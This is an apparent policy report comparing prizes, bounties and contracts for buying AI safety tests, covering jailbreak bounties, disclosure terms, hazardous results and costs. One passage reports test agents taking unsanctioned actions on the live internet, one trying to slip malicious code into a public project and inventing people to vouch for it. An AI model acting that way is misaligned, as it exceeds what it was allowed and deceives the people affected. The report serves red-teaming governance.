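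By May 2026 Inspect Evals had grown to more than 120 tests, and its maintainers decided that keeping them all reliable in one package was "not sustainable", according to *About the Register*. They stopped accepting code for new tests on 8 May. Authors now keep new tests in their own repositories and list them in a public register, which makes only minimal checks. By late November the maintainers were accepting changes to existing tests only from people they had approved in advance and asking everyone else to report faults with logs as evidence, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

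The register leaves most of the upkeep of new tests to their authors, who may lose interest or change jobs. A government can't easily do this with secret tests, because every author would have to keep a working copy and protect it for years. AISI therefore has to pay to maintain its bounty tests or drop those no longer worth the cost.

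## Handling hazardous results

AISI keeps its bounty tests secret so that models cannot train on them, but some results need protection because they could help somebody do serious harm. A sponsor has to plan for such results before a contest opens, because it cannot recover them once a few hundred strangers have copies.

### Three hazards

One hazard is harmful information in a model's answer, such as usable advice on making a weapon. Fixing the model doesn't remove this danger, because anyone with a copy of the answer can still use it.

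A method of defeating a model's guardrails is dangerous as long as any model is vulnerable to it. The developer of a hosted model can block the method, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. A method that works on one model can also work on others, as Dziemian and colleagues found in the contest on hidden instructions that CAISI helped analyse.

The test itself can also be hazardous. Questions written by weapons experts show which steps they consider difficult, and the marking guide explains how to get past them. Running a test for agents can do damage. The server test is safe only because its maker built a mock hosting company; otherwise, every run would place an order with a real firm.

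AISI had a much worse experience of this kind in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which it had given agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned action in about one in five of its 43 runs, compared with 8% of runs overall.

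In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules. Agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour. But a test bought from a stranger could easily contain the same mistake. AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

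Gray Swan takes similar precautions in its contests, according to Kahn. It builds simulated environments, has outsiders try to break out of them, and monitors the agents. A person must direct each agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

### Leaving out subjects and keeping guardrails on

The simplest control is to exclude dangerous subjects, as AISI did when it restricted its bounty to autonomous systems. A sponsor that does this can still admit anyone and publish nearly everything. However, the government learns nothing from the contest about the excluded subjects, which may be the ones it worries about most.

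A safe substitute can recover some of that knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers one language model's safety tests, uses the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Because this multiple-choice test is public, anyone can repeat the measurement, but developers can also train on the questions. Picking the right one of four answers is also very different from guiding a person through a procedure, and the report acknowledges that the test doesn't measure whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation.

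Sponsors can also limit entrants to models with their guardrails on, as Gray Swan does in all its public contests. A successful attack may still produce a dangerous answer, but if the model is on sale, the contest lets people do little that they couldn't already do.

However, guardrails can hide a model's weaknesses from the sponsor too. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, including one without any biological safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with full safeguards refused all the requests in one biology test. When OpenAI switched off the separate filters around an early version, the model itself rarely refused, so anyone who got past the filters would have met very little further resistance. Volunteers who attacked only the finished product would probably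 have missed this.

### Choosing who may enter

Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, some of them on models without guardrails. It vets the participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements.

Gray Swan's public contests are open to almost any adult. It bars participation from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba, but this doesn't exclude dangerous people who live elsewhere. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises a network of more than 23,000 people.

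A smaller group of entrants is safer even if the vetting is poor. Suppose one person in 1,000 would misuse or leak a dangerous result. Without background checks, the chance that at least one such person takes part is 86% with 2,000 entrants (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰) but about 5% with 50.

Those 50 may also find most of what the 2,000 would have found, since a few skilled people produce many of the findings in these contests. But the sponsor has to pick the right 50, and a check on scientific qualifications might well have excluded the Melbourne lawyer who did well in Gray Swan's early contests. A sponsor could avoid this by holding an open contest on harmless tasks and vetting only those who do well.

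AI companies check different things depending on what they are giving access to. For its biology bounty, OpenAI (2026) asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. When a customer wants a model without the usual filters, Anthropic examines whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protects information. A freelance tester would struggle to pass a check designed for organisations. But for models without the usual filters, information security may matter more than affiliation or experience, because an honest expert with a badly protected laptop can still leak the results.

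### What the biology bounties forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks that make their models answer dangerous questions about biology. In the round that opened in April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five of its questions without triggering moderation. In July it announced that the bounty would become a permanent private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne and pays up to $35,000.

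OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* may reveal that the programme exists and that they are taking part, but they need permission to discuss the question set, the safeguards, the models tested, the other participants or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed.

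| Programme | Who can enter | Models | What entrants may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's public contests | Adults, except from five countries | With guardrails | Their attacks, after a delay |
| Gray Swan's private contests | Vetted participants | Sometimes without guardrails | What their confidentiality agreements allow |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Latest model, with its current filters | That the programme exists and that they take part |
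| OpenAI's biology bounty | Invited experts and accepted applicants | Frontier models, from GPT-5.6 onwards | No prompts, answers or findings (April 2026 terms) |

Keeping the questions and answers secret makes sense because they stay dangerous after a fix. There is less reason to ban testers from ever mentioning a repaired jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that such terms protect the companies' reputations more than the public. They point out that testers have no clear right to tell a government about a jailbreak, or to tell another developer whose model has the same flaw. The companies also grade the submissions themselves, even though admitting to a serious jailbreak makes them look bad.

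Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. Their work may make them more sensitive than most people to restrictions on testers, but they have also seen how the system works in practice.

Strict terms probably also deterred some people from entering the bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter who was interested in OpenAI's bounty but thought signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". They also warn that people who reject the terms may publish their jailbreaks on social media instead, which would defeat the purpose of the secrecy.

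They propose instead an agreement that keeps full prompts and harmful answers confidential but lets researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also inform governments and any other affected developer. An independent expert would hear appeals over grading, and companies would publish statistics on how often they overruled that expert.

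Anthropic already runs an unpaid programme on less restrictive terms for jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from its Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure on Anthropic after the US government forced it to suspend the model. Another possible reason is that developers can patch software against a known attack, but no equivalent fix exists for a biological weapon.

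Publishing a general description of a flaw would still carry some risk. A skilled reader might reconstruct the method from a few sentences, and models from developers that had not fixed the flaw would remain vulnerable. A government could have a reviewer check each description before publication and set a deadline for the reply, so that the check could not become a permanent ban.

### Collecting results and telling the developer

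A contest platform can require entrants to make every attack on its own website. The sponsor then has a full record, and nobody has to email dangerous text. But the entrant usually sees the model's answer before the sponsor does, as in the contest on hidden instructions.

A sponsor could instead hide the model's answers, so that entrants never see dangerous text, and show only whether an attack had worked. Entrants would then find it much harder to learn from failures, and they could hardly challenge a wrong decision about an answer they had not seen. Such a contest would probably attract fewer skilled people.

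Collecting all submissions in one place creates a database of working attacks that somebody could steal or misuse. Gray Swan's general terms give the company and its partners an irrevocable licence to share submissions for any purpose. A government that sponsors a contest on hazardous subjects should agree before launch on a much shorter list of who can receive submissions.

The developer needs to be on that list because only it can fix a hosted model. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, with access to versions of the models that do not refuse requests. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

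Without such a relationship, a developer may not act on a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A company may also fear that a written record of a known danger will help someone sue it later. A public sponsor should therefore get each developer to name a contact and agree to a response time before the contest starts.

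A sponsor also has to decide which other companies to warn. AISI and CAISI received all the data from the contest on hidden instructions, so they could see when an attack on one company's model might also work on another's. They can pass on a warning only if the contest's terms allow it. A government should explicitly reserve that right in the terms, or it may find a shared flaw and be unable to tell some of the companies affected.

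### Delaying or withholding publication

According to Gray Swan, entrants in its public contests generally can't share attacks until all prizes have been distributed, and the rules for its Proving Ground and DEF CON 33 contest make them wait at least 30 days after the event ends. A fixed date is easy to understand and deters few entrants, because everyone knows when they can claim credit. But if attacks are published after 30 days, a developer that takes 40 days to fix a flaw would be exposed for ten days. A sponsor could extend the delay until the flaw is fixed, with a final limit so that a slow company can't block publication indefinitely.

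SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra went faster. It reported its first findings four days after getting access, and OpenAI then supplied a new version. This version refused every request in the test where the earlier one had rarely refused. SecureBio published a summary on 2 December 2026, 15 days after the model's release. By then OpenAI had dealt with the weakness, and the summary contains no prompts that would help an attacker.

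Sponsors can also publish some results and withhold the rest. Dziemian and colleagues turned their contest into a reusable test of 2,679 attacks. They released the software for running it but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on the open model Qwen and did not transfer to any closed model. Researchers can ask the organisers to run the full test on a new model, but they have to trust the organisers about the 96% of attacks they can't see.

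Withholding all results is the safest way to keep others from using the attacks, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the sponsor is being cautious or avoiding embarrassment. NIST raised the suspicion of embarrassment by not publishing its report on its 2024 exercise. A sponsor can reduce this problem by committing in advance to publish the number of attempts, the success rates and the date of each fix, which would give attackers little help.

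### Britain's advice on disclosure programmes

In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on programmes through which the public can report ways around a model's safeguards. Software companies have long invited outsiders to report security flaws, and AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* explores how far the same approach can work for AI. The advice covers both bounties and disclosure programmes. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that it draws partly on AISI's experience of judging Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest.

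The two agencies broadly welcomed the bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic. They thought such programmes could help keep safeguards up to date after a model's release, encourage responsible reporting, and give researchers practice. But they warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safe, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

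They advised developers to have mature security management first, because otherwise nobody may deal with the reports properly. A developer should also review its own model and address the weaknesses it finds before inviting the public. This avoids paying outsiders for flaws that staff could have found quickly, and it reduces the number of working attacks in circulation. The programme's scope should define what counts as success.

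The agencies also wanted reports to be easy to track and reproduce, with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them. That is good advice for most flaws, but making a dangerous biological answer easy to copy is risky. A sponsor could keep the text on one secure system and circulate only the identifier.

The two agencies asked for more research on the hardest questions: how public a programme should be, how to judge the severity of a flaw without knowing where people will use the model, and how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models. In the 2026 bounties, the companies answered the first question for themselves through their confidentiality terms, and a government that runs a bounty will also have to decide how public to make it.

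### A chemistry test without a crowd

For DualChem, the US government worked with one company instead of inviting the public. Scale AI and the US institute published the test in October 2026, 20 months after they announced their joint research agreement. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject. The institute and other government experts helped set the scope and question categories. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them.

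The questions concern "dual-use" chemistry, where the same procedure could serve legitimate research or a harmful purpose. Such a test would be difficult to buy through an open bounty. The sponsor would have to tell entrants which kinds of knowledge worried it. It would then receive hundreds of draft questions from people it had not vetted, and rejected entrants would keep their drafts.

Scale kept the questions private but published summary results. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks unaided and about 48% with a language model's help. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway, a finding officials can act on without seeing the questions.

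Secrecy prevents outside chemists from checking whether the questions are good and the marking is fair. Scale also has a commercial interest in the test's reputation, because it builds tests for governments and companies. An agency could ask a few cleared chemists from elsewhere to review a sample.

AI companies may still be able to see data that is withheld from the public. When a tester puts a secret question to a hosted model, the question passes through the developer's computers. The agency therefore needs either the developer's agreement not to store the question or a copy of the model on a machine the agency controls.

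### What a contract adds

Under a contract, an agency can require people with security clearances, specify where they work and control what they publish. Contest rules can impose some of the same conditions, but each one excludes some potential participants.

Security clearances are the hardest safeguard to reproduce in a contest. In Britain and the United States, people generally can't apply for a clearance on their own; an employer or a government body has to sponsor them. A contractor can keep cleared staff ready for the next job. A contest could admit only people who already hold a clearance, and the American civilian prize statute appears to allow such a rule if the agency announces it. But most of those people would be existing contractors and officials, and the officials couldn't win prizes for work that is part of their job.

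An agency can provide secure premises more easily for a short event. It could bring 30 finalists into a government building for two days, have them leave their phones at the door, and let them work only on its machines. It could hardly do this for a month-long contest. Even two days would exclude people who can't travel, and the agency might have to turn away foreigners whom it would have allowed to test a harmless chatbot online.

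Contest rules can also forbid publication and require entrants to delete their copies. They probably bind an entrant who signs, but they are hard to enforce. An agency can withhold a contractor's final payment until the contractor has returned everything, and the contractor has another reason to comply if it wants more work. A losing contestant, like most of those in the 2025 agent contest, has no payment to forfeit. Suing a volunteer in another country would be slow and wouldn't make the information secret again.

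An agency could pay every vetted entrant a fee for returning or deleting the material, which would give losing entrants a reason to comply. Paying 40 entrants £500 each would cost £20,000. The fee would also compensate people for work they can't show to an employer. But the agency can't verify that somebody has deleted every copy, and it would have to manage 40 small contracts alongside the prize.

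None of these measures lets an agency use secret intelligence in an open contest. If officials know that a particular group is trying to get a particular kind of help from AI, a contractor with cleared staff can build a test around that knowledge. The organisers of a public contest couldn't ask for such a test without revealing what the officials know.

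## Choosing between a prize and a contract

A contract gives an agency more control over secrets, so a prize needs some other advantage. Supporters of prizes usually point to speed and price. GSA, which advises federal agencies on contests, says it helps them get ideas "faster and at lower cost". An agency can check both claims, at least roughly, against the dates and prices of contracts for similar work.

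### Are prizes faster?

Several governments have advertised contracts for chemistry and biology tests of AI models. DSIT, AISI's parent department, invited bids for a £950,000 contract on 13 August 2024, with a deadline one month later (DSIT, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, 2024). Bidders had to keep their offers open for at least three months. The department received three bids and signed with the consultancy Deloitte on 10 February 2025, almost five months after the deadline (DSIT, *AISI ChemBio*, 2025).

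NIST announced a similar purchase on 2 April 2025 in *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*. Officials amended the documents repeatedly to answer bidders' questions, moved the deadline, and needed approvals under a presidential cost-cutting order before they could make any awards. NIST awarded agreements to five firms on 14 August.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under EU law, offered contracts worth €9.08 million in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The call was open by 17 July 2025, and bids were due on 25 August, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported. FAR.AI announced on 2 February 2026 that its consortium had won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

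| | Start | Until the last submission (for contracts, until the award) | From then until published results (for contracts, the length of the work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON red-teaming | 4 May 2023 | 3 months | Almost 8 months |
| Pentagon bias bounty | 29 January 2024 | 4–6 weeks | No public report |
| NIST GenAI text pilot | April 2024 | 9 months | About 5 months |
| NIST ARIA pilot | Spring 2024 | About 5 months | About a year |
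| AISI bounty | 5 November 2024 | 4 months | No public report |
| Agent contest sponsored by AISI | 8 March 2025 | 1 month | About 4 months |
| Palisade's bounty (private) | 5 August 2025 | 5 weeks | Under 2 months |
| *Contract:* AISI chemistry and biology | 13 August 2024 | 6 months | 12 months |
| *Contract:* NIST chemistry and biology | 2 April 2025 | 4½ months | 1 year, extendable to 5 |
| *Contract:* EU AI Office, first lot | By 17 July 2025 | 6½ months | 3 years |

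Prizes start sooner than contracts. AISI's bounty went from launch to final deadline in less time than any of the three contracts took to arrange. By that deadline AISI had tests ready to review, whereas a buyer who has just signed a contract is still waiting for them.

Judging entries and writing up results can cancel out the time a prize saves over a contract. ARIA took about a year and a half from announcement to report, and AISI's contract was due to take about as long from first notice to final delivery. A contractor can deliver work in stages, so AISI probably had some usable questions well before the contract ended. The agent contest was much quicker than ARIA, partly because AI judges scored its attacks immediately.

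Counting from the launch also leaves out much of the preparation. In the summer of 2023, about half a year before its contest opened, the Pentagon asked companies how they would run a bias bounty. AISI seems to have needed a contract before it could open its bounty. According to DSIT (2025), the department hired a company called Smarter Society to administer an "evaluation fund" from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025, so that AISI could "massively increase" its stock of tests. The notice doesn't mention the bounty, but the company probably ran it, because the bounty opened 15 days after the contract began and closed 16 days before the contract ended.

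That contract took only 12 days to award after bidding closed, because the department used a dynamic purchasing system, a list of suppliers that have already qualified to bid. AISI ordered other work from the AI company Faculty through a list of this kind in December 2024. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) sets an initial term of three months for that order, which is shorter than the bounty. However, it is hard for outsiders to work out how long orders like these take to arrange. DSIT's *LLM Bio Benchmarking* (2024) records a purchase of biology tests for which the department did not have to publish an opportunity notice, so the public record doesn't show when the process began.

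An agency can also award a contract without competition. In February 2024 DSIT paid Rethink Priorities £155,011.76 for sets of test tasks, on the grounds that nobody else could supply them "owing to technical reasons", according to its *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)*. Seventeen months later, 18 bidders competed for AISI's £5 million contract for research and tests, and Rethink Priorities' British arm won. The two jobs may have differed, and the market had time to grow, but an official who believes that only one supplier exists should check for others before giving up on competition.

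A prize is therefore faster than an open tender, but not clearly faster than an order from a supplier the agency has already approved. An agency that has neither a contest platform nor a list of approved suppliers will need months to set one up.

### What the whole programme costs

A bounty's advertised payments can be less than half of its cost. In the invented programme from the discussion of AISI's bounty, 100 people submit designs, 25 build a test and 20 succeed. The agency pays £7,500 for each accepted test, which is 50 hours at the middle of AISI's range. Reviewers, at £50 an hour, spend two hours on each design and 12 on each finished test, and a platform charges £40,000. Maintenance costs £2,350 per test in the first year, as it did for Inspect Evals.

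| | Cost to the agency | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for 20 tests | £150,000 | – |
| Entrants' work (1,625 hours at £100) | – | £162,500 |
| Computing awards | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Staff review (500 hours) | £25,000 | £25,000 |
| Platform and administration | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| First year of maintenance | £47,000 | £47,000 |
| **Total** | **£312,000** | **£324,500** |
| **Per accepted test** | **£15,600** | **£16,225** |

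The right-hand column leaves out the payments because they only move money from taxpayers to entrants. Adding the payments to the value of the entrants' work would count the winners' hours twice. The 80 unsuccessful entrants worked 625 of the 1,625 hours and were paid nothing.

Suppose the agency instead hires a firm to build the same 20 tests in 1,000 hours. Computing and maintenance cost the same as before, but the agency reviews only the 20 finished tests, for £12,000. If running the procurement takes £25,000 of staff time, the contract costs £134,000 plus the firm's fee. It is cheaper than the bounty if the firm charges less than £178 an hour and delivers 20 sound tests. These assumptions favour the contract, since some of the firm's tests would probably need repairs, but the example shows that a bounty can lose its price advantage once the agency pays reviewers and administrators.

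Figures for the cost of running a prize are mostly missing. The contract with Smarter Society was worth £2.3 million, but DSIT does not say how much of this went to entrants and how much to the company. For Palisade's small bounty, which paid out $3,750, at least seven people helped to evaluate submissions and three worked on an evaluation portal, according to Turtayev and colleagues. Open calls for grants need reviewers too. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners used more than 150 external reviewers and an expert panel to choose 20 projects in one round. If each external reviewer spent one day on it, that comes to at least seven and a half days per chosen project, not counting the panel's time.

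Other organisations may bear part of the cost. Arcadia Impact held an event in London to help people design tests for AISI's bounty, where staff from AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research ran workshops. Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations* lists 49 attendees and a separate prize pool of £3,400. Only the time of AISI's own employee would appear as a cost in AISI's accounts.

Unpaid work isn't always a loss to the person who does it. *Getting started with model evaluations* is by a blogger who was taking an introductory course on AI safety and wanted to learn. Valuing a student's practice at £100 an hour overstates the cost, but an experienced engineer who gives up paid work may lose more.

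Losing bidders for contracts also go unpaid. The British and American governments both warn in their notices that they will not cover the cost of bidding. If each of the 17 losing bids for AISI's £5 million contract took 80 hours at £100 an hour, the losers spent £136,000 in total. But a losing bounty entrant may have built a whole test, rather than just written a proposal.

A contract's price can also rise. DSIT initially estimated that same contract at £2.5 million, half its final value, and did not explain the increase. A ranked prize with a fixed pot avoids this risk, although judging it can take more staff time than planned.

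### What economists say about the choice

*Incentives for innovation* (Clancy and Moschini, 2013) explains that governments intervene because research is expensive and other people can often use the results without paying for them. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts as ways to intervene. Patents are of little use for a secret test, because an applicant has to publish the invention and the government may be the only customer, so the choice is between prizes and contracts.

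In Wright's analysis, the choice depends on how much the sponsor knows. If it knows as much as the researchers about costs and chances of success, a contract has an advantage because the sponsor can decide how many teams should try. With a prize, each team decides whether to enter, and too many may do so.

Suppose a sound server test is worth £60,000 to an agency. Each attempt costs £5,000 and has a 30% chance of success, so the chance that at least one of *n* teams succeeds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. A fourth team adds £6,174 of expected value (0.3 × 0.7³ × £60,000), more than its £5,000 cost, but a fifth adds only £4,322. The agency should therefore hire four teams, which would cost £20,000 and give it a 76% chance of getting a sound test.

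If the agency instead offers the full £60,000 to one winner, each of *n* teams wins £60,000 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)/*n* on average. This exceeds the £5,000 cost of entering for up to 11 teams, so 11 enter. The chance of success rises to 98%, but the seven extra teams spend £35,000 on work that adds only about £13,200 of expected value. A prize of £28,000 would have attracted just four teams. But to set that prize, the agency would need to know every team's costs and chances, and in that case it could hire four teams directly.

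A prize works better than a contract when teams know more than the agency about their own chances of success. Suppose ten teams look equally good on paper, but two have an 80% chance of success and the other eight have 5%. Each team knows which kind it is. If the agency hires two at random for £10,000 in total, it gets a sound test 37% of the time. A £12,000 prize attracts only the two strong teams, because a weak team could expect to win £600 at most for work that costs it £5,000. The agency then gets a sound test 96% of the time and pays £11,520 on average.

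Real buyers compare bids rather than hiring at random. For the £5 million contract, DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. Real entrants don't always know their own chances, and beginners enter contests they are unlikely to win. The case for a prize is strongest when bidders' past work is a poor guide to who will succeed, as in Gray Swan's early contests, where the most successful participant was a lawyer.

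The example also assumes that the agency can recognise a sound test. If it can't, the prize goes to whoever produces the most convincing imitation. A contract also carries this risk, but the agency can watch the work as it develops. Faculty's order required weekly reports and meetings, named key staff on both sides, and included a procedure for correcting failures.

Three features of a job favour a contract even when the agency can specify the result, and the first is expensive preparation. If a biology test needs £200,000 of laboratory work and one entrant in five wins, the prize has to be £1 million for entrants to break even on average. The £950,000 contract with Deloitte included studies of how much AI models help people with biological tasks, and Deloitte was to subcontract laboratory work. Few freelancers could have paid for such studies in the hope of a prize.

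A contract also has an advantage when evaluators need access to an unreleased model or secret intelligence. Each additional entrant given that access could leak the material, so the wide participation that makes a prize attractive becomes a disadvantage.

The third is a continuing duty. A prizewinner is finished once the sponsor has paid, whereas a contractor can agree to maintain a test, answer questions and keep the same people available. Under Faculty's order, AISI owns what the company develops and can refuse, with reasonable justification, to let Faculty reuse the work. AISI also pays monthly at agreed rates, so it bears more of the risk that the work goes badly than it would under a bounty.

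Maurer and Scotchmer argue that ways of paying for innovation can be compared only within specific creative environments. *Prizes vs Patents*, a summary of the research, likewise concludes that the best choice depends on what the sponsor knows. Two offices that want the same server test could therefore reasonably buy it in different ways if only one employs people who know the market.

### What the federal record shows

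American agencies have much more experience with prizes than with testing AI, and that experience should be useful here. In the *FY2014 Implementation Federal Prize Authority Report*, the White House science office argued that prizes let agencies pay only for success, without having to predict which team will succeed, and reach people beyond the "usual suspects". It supported these claims with examples of well-designed contests. Because the examples are successes, they show that prizes can work, but not how often prizes fail or what a contract would have delivered for the same money.

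A contest may not reach new people. In 2015 the government used 18 challenges to improve the International Space Station's email system and received 24 entries, according to Route Fifty's *Challenges grow up* (2016). If every challenge attracted at least one entry, at most six had more than one for the judges to choose from. The project still produced a better email system, which suggests that a contest can succeed with very little competition, though the agency then has much less protection against a poor entry.

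Prize money offered under the civilian statute rose from $247,000 in fiscal 2011 to over $37 million in fiscal 2018, and the median prize more than doubled to $80,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) found "limited information on their effectiveness" and suggested that Congress might compare prizes with grants and contracts. The growth shows that agencies liked prizes, but it is only weak evidence that prizes were better value than grants or contracts.

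The White House said in a 2012 report that prizes were not necessarily "the right tool for every problem", and GSA's David McClure said they added to contracting but did not replace it wholesale, according to Federal News Network's *White House touts success of agency challenges* (2012).

An agency could produce better evidence at little extra cost by buying ten tests through a bounty and ten through a contract, all to the same written standard, and comparing the cost of those that still worked a year later. AISI could almost have done this in the winter of 2024–25, when its bounty was open and it was also arranging contracts and offering research grants of up to £200,000. But the contracts and the bounty covered different subjects, so even AISI's internal figures might not allow a fair comparison.

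### A way to decide

An agency can make most of the choice before it speaks to a lawyer or a supplier:

1. Write the rule for accepting a result, and have two people apply it separately to a few sample entries. If they disagree, fix the rule before offering money for results.
2. List what a capable stranger would need to do the work. If the list includes an unreleased model, secret intelligence or hazardous material, use a contract with vetted people.
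3. Estimate the cost of an attempt and the chance of being paid. If the break-even payment is more than the agency can afford, divide the work into stages or use a contract.
4. Name the people who could do the job. If the names are easy to find and the agency trusts them, ask for bids. If the best person could be almost anyone, use a prize.
5. Decide who will maintain the result, and set money aside for this even if a prize pays for the original work.
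6. Compare the full cost and the finishing date with those of an order from an approved supplier. If a prize is neither cheaper nor quicker and is unlikely to find anyone new, it isn't worth running.

**A new agent test.** The server test does well on the early steps. A program can check whether the right page appears, and reviewers can try to cheat the scorer before they accept it. An outsider needs only Inspect, a mock hosting company and access to a commercial model to take part. An attempt costs about £5,000, but a design stage and a computing award make that affordable. Good ideas could come from any programmer who has run a server. A sensible choice is a bounty with a capped number of payments, plus a small contract for maintenance.

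A contract is better if the agency wants 50 tests that all use the same simulated internet, because 50 separate prize winners would build 50 simulations, most of them incompatible. The agency should hire one team to build the simulation, and could still offer a bounty for tasks to run inside it. A contract is also better if the agency needs the test within weeks and has a supplier ready, since AISI's applicants waited up to five weeks just to hear whether their designs had passed.

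**A search for bias in a chatbot.** This search fails at the first step if the rule says only that an answer must be "biased", as the Pentagon's judges discovered. A stricter rule might ask for 100 pairs of job applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex. Suppose the chatbot changes its recommendation in 20 pairs and favours the man in 15 of those. A chatbot with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 4% of the time. An entrant who tried 25 sets of applications could expect to find one such result by luck, so the agency should rerun the test on new applications before paying.

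With that rule in place, a prize makes sense, because the agency can't know who will think of the right comparison. Someone who has been turned down for jobs may well think of one that a professional tester would miss. The agency should also pay participants a flat fee, or it will hear mainly from people who can afford to work for nothing. It should hire graders with no connection to the entrants, and pay once for each underlying pattern, however many examples it receives. If it wants to know how often the chatbot is biased in ordinary use, it needs a contractor to run the comparisons on a representative sample of requests.

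**For a biology test of an unreleased model**, the procedure stops at the second step, because the work requires access to the model before release and may produce dangerous answers. Governments have mostly chosen contracts for this work too. AISI left biology out of its bounty and bought biology tests by contract, and NIST and the AI Office also hired specialists. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* puts the value of the EU lot at about €1.8 million. The lot includes risk modelling, test development, red-teaming and regular briefings over three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The tender also asked for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", according to the European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. It would be hard to secure all of this through a prize.

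The contract has to be in place before the model is ready for testing, because a developer may give testers only a few weeks with a new model, and none of the three tenders in the table produced an award in under four months. NIST's arrangement handles this fairly well. Its agreements with the five firms settle the general terms, and NIST then issues separate orders as needed, up to a total of $3 million, according to Signature Science, one of the five. By December 2025, NIST had committed $331,800 to another of the firms, SecureBio, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*.

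Few organisations can do this work, so governments and AI companies often use the same ones. SecureBio will also write biology tests for the European Commission and measure how human experts do on them (SecureBio 2026), and it has done biology testing for OpenAI. When governments use the same specialists, their results are easier to compare, but the governments could also share one organisation's blind spots. An agency could find new specialists by running an open contest on harmless biology questions and vetting the best entrants. It should also ask all suppliers which AI companies they work for, and avoid having the same team test a model for both its developer and the government.
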